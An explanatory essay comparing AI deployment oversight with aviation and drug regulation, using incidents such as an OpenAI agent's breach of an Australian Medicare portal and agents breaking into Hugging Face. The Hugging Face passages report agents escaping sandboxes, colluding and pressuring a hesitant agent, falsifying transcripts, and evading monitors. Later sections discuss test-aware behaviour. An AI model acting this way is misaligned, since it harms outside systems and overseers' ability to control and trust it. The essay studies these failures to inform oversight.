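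The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so it can blame the FAA as well as the airline or manufacturer. The board can only recommend changes, but the department must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. AI has no equivalent body, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave them access.

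The FAA issues an order called an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive identifies the aircraft it covers and the required inspection or repair, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying. Each aircraft is registered to an owner, so the authorities know which aircraft an order covers and who has to carry it out.

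These orders can work quickly even when the fault is in software. In October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue suddenly pitched downwards, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November, the European regulator issued an emergency directive that affected about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a few hours' work to return to the previous version, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed a fix.

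Airlines could go back because they had a certified older version whose behaviour they knew. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in the same way, but made the decision alone.

### How an approved product may change

Fixing a fault makes the product slightly different, so regulators have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Under both drug and aircraft rules, the requirements depend on how important the change is.

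To change an approved drug, a US drug maker files a supplement to its original application or, if the change is minor, lists the change in an annual report. It must wait for approval before making a major change, such as a new manufacturing method that could affect the drug's strength or purity. It can make many moderate changes 30 days after filing, unless the FDA objects. It can usually strengthen a safety warning immediately, because delay could hurt patients.

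Under the "changed product rule" for aircraft, a significantly altered design must normally meet current safety standards, not those in force when the original was approved. If the change is extensive enough, the company needs a new type certificate. Otherwise, the maker can keep using the older standards for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. These exceptions avoid a lot of pointless testing, but they also give manufacturers a reason to keep modifying old designs. Boeing, for example, certified the 737 MAX under a type certificate that dates from 1967.

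Neither system suits a product that changes every month. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some changes to medical devices before companies make them. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, a "predetermined change control plan" should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The company could not use the plan to add tumour diagnosis, because the device has to keep its approved purpose.

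Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, want trials to allow medical AI systems to change while they are being tested. They criticise what they call the linear model, in which developers train a system, freeze it, test it and then deploy it. Under "dynamic deployment", the system would keep learning from new data and user feedback during the trial. Researchers would continuously measure how the whole arrangement performed, including the doctors who use the system and the way it fits into their work.

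Updating a system during its trial would produce evidence about the version hospitals really use, instead of an old one. But the average result could be misleading. If the error rate falls from 8% in the first half of the trial to 4% in the second, the average is 6%, the same as if it rises from 4% to 8%. Researchers would have to report the trend as well as the average, and decide beforehand how much deterioration would make them stop or return to an earlier version.

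A change control plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a brain scanner. Model H's developer could list the tools the model may use and the tests each update must pass, but it could not easily say what the model is for.

### What AI developers have to report

Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. The table compares the main reporting duties with the one for drug makers. The EU's AI Act only requires reports "without undue delay". The EU deadlines in the table come from the accompanying code of practice, which developers may choose to sign.

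| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for drug makers | Serious side effects that are not on the label | 15 days | FDA |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
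| California's Senate Bill 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | A state office |

California's definition also covers some cases where nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. But most of the incidents these laws cover are disasters or close to it. Airlines report engine shutdowns even when the aircraft lands safely, but AI developers mostly have no legal duty to report comparable failures.

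Public databases fill part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the press. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Journalists and researchers can use such a database to see how often certain problems make the news, but it will miss any incident a company keeps secret.

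### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody told the government for almost three months. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in public models, to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

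Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get private data from one health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server follow its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

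OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it the next day. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he made it public a few days later. He wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

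OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that this had been a mistake and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

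A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have brought the email forward by two weeks, to 27 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward to 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, and it isn't clear that any of the laws in the table would have applied even if the victim had been local. California's definition probably would not cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. EU law mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and this was an internal test.

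On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incidents that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that cases affecting an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track". A company has good reason not to publish details of a security hole before its owner has fixed it, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner, which the company can send on the day it discovers the problem.

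Another incident was also disclosed late. According to Nolan (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a more encouraging way, by searching records of billions of agent runs for signs of misbehaviour, much as the FDA searches health records for side effects. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. AI developers can keep a far more detailed record of what their products did than any drug company can. But OpenAI decides what to look for in its own records and when to tell anyone, whereas with Sentinel the FDA chooses the question and other organisations hold the data.

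In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Albanese said AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date.

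Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. This would resemble the protection for pilots who admit mistakes. It would be most useful for near misses, which companies could otherwise hide with little risk of discovery.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government forced Fable 5 off the market. The two were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted organisations got Mythos. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

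On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the US. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic objected at once. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

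Anthropic's later tests supported the objection. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension removed very little danger. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion. The government was also reacting to a bypass found within days of launch, and it may have wanted to know whether worse ones would follow.

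The order relied on export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology and are a poor fit for a flaw that any user could exploit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of these controls. An airworthiness directive would have described the unsafe condition and what the manufacturer had to do about it, but Anthropic had to work out the remedy with officials while its customers waited.

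The remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that government testers at CAISI consider both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither account gives a minimum block rate for Fable's return.

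Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a common scale for such bypasses, or jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. The scale could help a government decide when to act, although Anthropic's proposal includes no threshold score for a recall.

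### Published weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the order could have stopped new downloads from official sites but not the use of existing copies.

Even near-perfect cooperation would not be enough to withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy and 99.9% of them delete it when the government tells them to. Ten copies remain, and any one of them can be duplicated thousands of times at almost no cost. A forgotten bottle of Vioxx, by contrast, contains a fixed number of pills, and a grounded airliner is hard to hide and even harder to duplicate. The developer also can't force users to install a safety update. They can keep the old version, remove its safeguards with further training, and run it on a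 computer with no internet connection, where nobody will be monitoring it.

The effect of a recall also depends on what else is available. One of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that usually publishes its models' weights. So an attacker who lost access to Fable could probably have done the same work with a model that no government could switch off.

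Open weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission, and let a hospital keep using exactly the version it tested. But a developer that publishes weights cannot later withdraw the model, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

### When the model keeps changing

A company can fix a hosted model overnight, but the results of earlier tests may not apply to the updated version. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that an AI provider's update can change how a medical or financial product behaves even if the company selling the product has not changed its own code. A hospital's software could pass its tests in March and fail them in April without anyone at the hospital knowing it had changed.

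Fable may be an example. After it returned, a group called BridgeMind repeated its programming tests and reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to an older model, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified these scores, but Anthropic said that the classifier would block more harmless programming requests and that blocked requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who tested Fable in its first three days would have had good reason to test it again.

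Frequent updates also limit how much anyone can learn about each version. Suppose Model H has 100,000 sessions a day and runs for *T* days without a severe incident before its next update. By the rule of three, its severe incident rate could still be as high as 3/(100,000 × *T*) per session (the 95% upper confidence limit).

| Time between updates | Sessions per version | Incident rate that a clean record cannot rule out |
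|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 200,000 | 15 per million |
| 14 days | 1.4 million | About 2 per million |
| 30 days | 3 million | 1 per million |
| 300 days | 30 million | 1 per 10 million |

A company that updates Model H every two weeks therefore cannot show from one version's record alone that the rate is below one in a million. It has to argue that some evidence from earlier versions still applies.

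Aircraft makers can often show, one part at a time, that earlier tests still apply after a change. New seats don't affect the engines, so old engine tests still count. But further training can alter numbers throughout a neural network, and training meant to improve a model's coding might also change how it responds to a distressed user. Adding a separate classifier is easier to assess because the model underneath can stay the same. Earlier tests of what that model can do would then remain valid, but the company would have to repeat tests of what users receive.

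Developers could make this easier by giving every version a permanent label, announcing each change, and keeping old versions available for comparison. They would still need the power to shut down a version with a serious flaw, even if a hospital had just finished testing it.

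## When can deployment not teach what needs to be known?

Suppose the developer of Model H stopped updating it, so that every session added to the record of a single version. The record would soon be very long, but the company would still learn little from it about some of the worst things the model might do. The reasons lie in the assumptions behind the rule of three.

### Where the rule of three comes from

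If each of *n* independent uses has a chance *p* of causing harm, the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, at least one harm would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The 95% level is a convention, and for 99% confidence the bound would be 4.6/*n*.

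For a trial of 3,000 patients with no severe reactions, that limit is 1 in 1,000. If Model H completes 3 million sessions without a severe incident, the limit is 1 in a million. But people use software much more often than they start a new drug. If 100 million people each used Model H once a day, a rate of 1 in a million would mean 100 severe incidents every day.

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. There are about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

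Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer, because they would have fewer fatal crashes to count. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

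AI developers rarely have this problem. At 100 million sessions a day, Model H would complete 3 million in about 45 minutes. But a large number of sessions is reassuring only if the sessions are independent, somebody notices the harm, and the rate of harm stays the same when access widens.

### Faults that every copy shares

Reactions to a drug are largely independent, apart from exceptions such as a contaminated batch, but copies of Model H share their faults.

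Suppose Model H deletes files whenever a popular website shows a certain error message, which happens on one day in 50. The company should then count days instead of sessions. A month with 3 million clean sessions contains only 30 independent observations, and by the rule of three the chance of a bad day could still be almost 10%. The company would have a 55% chance of not seeing the fault that month. It might then widen access to 100 million people, many of whom would lose files on the same day.

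### Harms to people who are not users

OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. It describes finding them by having AI models read conversations for signs that the user was badly served, which can work even if the user has not noticed a problem.

The method should be good at finding faulty code or bad advice, but it is less suited to finding harm to people other than the user. A fraudster who gets a convincing letter from Model H will be satisfied with it, and the victim takes no part in the conversation.

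A control group may not reveal such harm either. Suppose a company gives Model H to a random half of a town's residents, and some of them use it to run phone scams. The scammers will call people in both halves, so a comparison between the halves will show little difference even if fraud has doubled. Similarly, an antibiotic trial can show that patients recover, but resistant bacteria may later infect people who never took the drug. To detect such harm, researchers have to compare whole towns or hospitals, or compare records from before and after the release.

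### When the first case is too late

A small release limits the damage only if the damage depends on how many people have the product. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10 million chance of using Model H to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% among the first 1,000 users and about 1% among the next 100,000. Among 100 million users, the company should expect ten catastrophes. The first two stages would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, but one that happened then would do as much damage as one that happened later.

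The engineering arguments behind aviation's one-in-a-billion limit help somewhat here, but aircraft engineers don't have to account for millions of people looking for ways to crash the aircraft.

Attackers can change *p* itself. Suppose getting past Model H's safeguards takes 10,000 attempts on average. Until somebody succeeds, the company will see a perfect record. Once that person publishes the method, anyone can copy it, and it may work almost every time until the company blocks it. An early user who finds a weakness may also keep quiet about it until the model has more users to attack.

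Safeguards also don't always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI's safety documentation for two newer models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

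OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on this "evaluation awareness" in models that often reasoned about how OpenAI was evaluating them, a habit the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The result is surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the explanation is what the model thinks the test is for. A model that believes it is taking a hacking test, for instance, might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

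The tests were still useful for comparing models, since models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. But a company deciding whether to widen access also needs to know how often its model will misbehave. If a test overstates that rate for one model and understates it for another, the company can't apply the same correction to both.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. thezvi concludes that future versions will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's finding, but the trend is bad for anyone who relies on tests. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

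Releasing a model with limited permissions can be as misleading as an artificial test. If Model H can only suggest commands to its first 1,000 users, their experience will show whether the suggestions are good, but not whether the model would wait for approval if it could run the commands itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, which it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not plan to release. That model had no customers, so a release plan that measured exposure by number of users would have put its exposure at zero.

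The agents got into OpenAI's own research systems, an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and dozens of Hugging Face servers. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they reached there was five datasets with solutions to the hacking test. They also downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI could stop the agents afterwards, but it couldn't make sure nobody had kept the test data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but calls it the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

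METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together, they achieved things that none could have managed alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the rest.

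This is a stronger dependence than a shared fault, because one agent's misbehaviour made others more likely to misbehave. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Testing each agent separately would not have shown how they influence one another.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks that the test's designers had included by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as early reports had said. They apparently believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for that, so the attack could not have improved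 their scores. In this case, the agents behaved worse because they knew they were in a test.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Drug trial records can be incomplete, as when a patient forgets to report a headache, but the drug cannot alter them. An AI developer that wants to learn from its logs therefore has to protect them from the model it is studying.

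The investigators had only a short time on site. Their investigation also did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, and their data lacked a small part of the agents' communication.

### When evidence doesn't carry over

The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. But according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents. A model can therefore be much more dangerous to test than an earlier one of similar size.

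OpenAI saw a similar change in its model for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. Even if earlier models had stayed inside the sandbox for a long time, that would have been poor evidence that it was secure, because they had hardly tested it.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a model stays in use. Suppose relying on Model H for a year makes people noticeably worse at checking its work, and the company replaces it with a new version every three months. By the time anyone notices the problem, users will have been through four versions and a fifth will be on sale. Researchers will struggle to tell which version caused the problem. Vioxx stayed the same drug for five years, so Merck could at least compare people who had taken it for a long time with people who had not.

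### Would OpenAI notice the attack today?

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack to test whether its newer monitoring would have detected it. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

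Thirty hours was a comfortable margin for stopping the agents before the July breach. In September, confusion among OpenAI's staff let a different run continue for about two and a half hours after an alert. The same delay in July would still have left more than a day.

But the replay was OpenAI's own test, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check. The company's monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running during the July tests, so at least part of the improvement comes from switching them on. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, which makes the recording an easier test than a new attack would be. A newer model might also try to avoid the monitoring, which recorded agents can't do.

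The system's random checks should help with unfamiliar failures. Its first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI also sends a second reviewer a random 5% of the activity that this layer does not flag. If the first layer always misses a certain failure, each occurrence still has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. After about 60 occurrences, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer has received at least one. Random checks are therefore a good way to find a failure that keeps happening, but they would probably miss a disastrous failure that happens only once.

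### Can near misses give enough warning?

Defenders of learning from deployment can point out that a company could learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do from engine shutdowns. Suppose agents escape from their sandbox in 60 of every million runs, and one escape in 100 leads to a serious breach. The company should then expect 0.6 breaches per million runs, even if it has not yet had one. By itself, a million runs without a breach would show only that the rate is probably below three per million.

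The figure of one in 100 is the weak point. An escape may be harmless if the model then gives up, but not if it keeps looking for a way into other systems. The number of escapes could stay the same while each became much more dangerous.

There were warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. Agents left their first message for one another on 12 May and reached the internet by 26 May, when an internal team noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it without knowing how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

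Near misses gave OpenAI about six weeks' warning, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what others in the company had seen. This is as much a reason to improve the reporting of near misses as to doubt their value. But there may be fewer warnings in future, because a model that was better at hiding its actions would leave fewer near misses to find. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

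### Do small steps keep old evidence relevant?

The central argument for iterative deployment is that lessons from one model still apply to a slightly more capable one. This is reasonable for a single step, but the uncertainty grows with each further step. If a safety finding has a 95% chance of still holding with each new model, it has only about a 60% chance of still holding after ten (0.95¹⁰). A company therefore has to repeat its important tests, even when no single change seems large enough to require it.

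A company also has to learn the right lesson from each failure. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, warns that repeatedly patching the latest symptom risks disaster later. In July, for example, OpenAI's security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The underlying problem was that the agents would look for another route whenever they couldn't complete a task.

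### What a safety case can add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can supply evidence that a company could not safely get by exposing people to the system. For the July tests, the main claim would have been that testing the models would not harm anyone outside OpenAI. That claim would have depended on at least three others: the agents could not reach the internet, they could not communicate with one another, and staff would notice an escape in time to stop it.

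OpenAI could have checked each of these claims before the tests, for example by having skilled testers attack the barriers and by staging a fake escape to see who responded. Its own team had already seen evidence in late May that contradicted the claim about the internet. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to continue, it should have halted the tests at that point until it had a better argument.

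Testing safeguards separately also takes much less evidence than testing them together. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 run in 1,000 and monitors miss 1 escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 100,000. Showing that rate directly would take about 300,000 runs without an undetected escape, by the rule of three. Showing the two separate rates would take about 3,000 sandbox tests and 300 monitor tests, all without a failure.

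As with an aircraft's backup systems, the benefit of having several barriers depends on whether they fail independently. A model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to avoid the monitors. In July, a single internal service let agents both communicate and reach the internet, so two barriers that had seemed separate failed together.

A safety case can also rest on a mistaken assumption. In its work on the 737 MAX, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Nobody can argue against a danger they have not thought of, but real use sometimes reveals one, so a company should update its safety case whenever an incident contradicts it. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty about self-driving cars to remain even with better methods than test driving.

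### When staged exposure is informative

A small first stage is most useful for learning about harms that appear quickly, that someone notices, and that people can recover from. The company also needs enough independent observations, and the model and its users have to be similar at the next stage. Only some of the harms that Model H could cause meet these conditions.

| Possible harm from Model H | Would a first stage of a few weeks reveal it? | What else would the company need? |
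|---|---|---|
| It deletes a user's files | Usually, if it happens often enough and users notice | Checks for rare events that affect every copy at once |
| It helps users to defraud strangers | Rarely, because those users won't complain | Reports from victims, banks or police |
| It makes people worse at checking its work over a year | No | A stable version and a comparison group for at least a year |
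| It exceeds its authority once it has more permissions | No, if the first users' version lacks them | Tests with those permissions in a secure setting |
| It helps one user to kill many people | No, except through a disaster | A convincing safety case before anyone gets access |

Even for deleted files, the company has to learn from a problem while what it learns still applies. Let *D* be the time it takes to detect a problem, *C* the time it takes to correct it, and *G* the time it takes for capability to double, measured, for example, by the length of task a model can complete. Capability grows by a factor of 2^((*D* + *C*)/*G*) while the company detects and corrects the problem.

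| Time to detect and correct | If capability doubles every year | If it doubles every four months | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times | About 4,000 times |

If the company thinks its evidence holds for models up to *k* times as capable as the one it studied, *D* + *C* must be less than *G* × log₂*k*. With *k* at 1.5 and capability doubling every four months, that limit is about ten weeks. No one knows the right value of *k*, and the July attack shows that a model can become more dangerous without a large increase in scale. The calculation still shows that a company can keep its evidence relevant by slowing its progress, as well as by finding and fixing problems faster.

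OpenAI's correction took longer than ten weeks. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and the company restarted its largest training run under new requirements on 28 August, 94 days later. The correction was still incomplete then, because another model escaped to the internet in September. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, 54 days into that period, although some staff had known since late May that agents were getting online. A monitor that raises an alert within 30 minutes can shorten that delay only if someone with the authority to stop the tests acts on it.

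## What would an approval regime for AI look like, and what would it cost?

Even if a monitor raises an alarm quickly, the company still decides whether to stop. An approval regime would give part of that decision to a regulator. The company would have to submit evidence before specified steps, such as releasing a model, and could not legally proceed until the regulator accepted the evidence.

### Permission to train and permission to release

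*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan, based mainly on the way the FAA issues type certificates. It imagines a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy. The agency would oversee only models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no model had passed in mid-2024. A company would need its permission to move from each phase to the next:

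1. **Planning.** The company reports how much computing power it intends to use, which determines whether the rules apply.
2. **Before training.** The company describes the model, the training schedule and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before authorising the training.
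3. **Training.** The company tests the unfinished model at those points and compares the results with its predictions. Meanwhile, the agency draws up a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the company plans a test for each one.
4. **Before release.** The company runs the tests. The agency verifies the results and decides where and how the company may offer the model.
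5. **After release.** The company maintains the agreed safeguards, and the agency can order a recall.

The predictions work as a stopping rule. If the model is more capable than predicted, the company must revise its forecast and may have to strengthen its security. The board can also halt training, for example if the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through. A company could avoid such surprises by predicting very high capabilities, but it would have to pay for stronger security from the start.

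This is a good idea because a forecast can turn out wrong before anyone gets hurt. But it would catch only the kinds of change that the tests measure, and it might have missed the persistence that made the research model in the Hugging Face attack so dangerous.

The certification basis would be harder to write. The FAA's requirements are very specific. Emergency lights, for instance, must last at least ten minutes after a landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions. *Certified Safe* proposes that AI requirements be just as easy to test, and complete enough that a model meeting all of them is ready for release. It concedes that nobody yet has a reliable way to write such a list.

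The plan also uses aviation's safety record as evidence, citing only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit for the record, so it doesn't show how much certification alone would improve safety.

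### Should regulators approve models or their uses?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's approach, especially its rules for the riskiest medical devices. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on, are at least as complex as those devices and more novel. It proposes requiring one approval for the model itself and another for high-risk uses. If a hospital supplier wanted to build a diagnostic tool on Model H, the model would need approval first, and then a health regulator would review the tool.

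The Ada Lovelace Institute wants outside auditors to contribute evidence and suggests testing models under real conditions in a controlled setting. Developers would bear the burden of proof and help pay for the regulator through compulsory fees. For a sense of scale, the institute notes that Britain's aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) doubts that the FDA's methods suit general-purpose models, as opposed to the products built on them. A regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool finds tumours and how often it raises a false alarm, but it can't list everything that might go wrong with a model that millions of people will use for different purposes. For such models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks that spread through a system. At a minimum, developers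 should document their models well enough for others to evaluate the products built on them.

The institute also wants companies to show that their products work, because a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of a benefit. The benefit should extend beyond the customer. For example, an employer who uses Model H to screen job applicants may be satisfied with it even if it rejects the wrong people.

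| Proposal | What would need approval? | Who would decide? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Large training runs, then release | A new federal agency | Capability forecasts, security checks and tests agreed before release |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The model, then high-risk uses | An AI regulator for models, existing agencies for uses | Developers' documentation, outside audits, possibly controlled trials |
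| AI Now Institute | Endorses no particular regime, but thinks FDA methods fit applications best | Left open | Evidence that a product is both safe and effective for its purpose |

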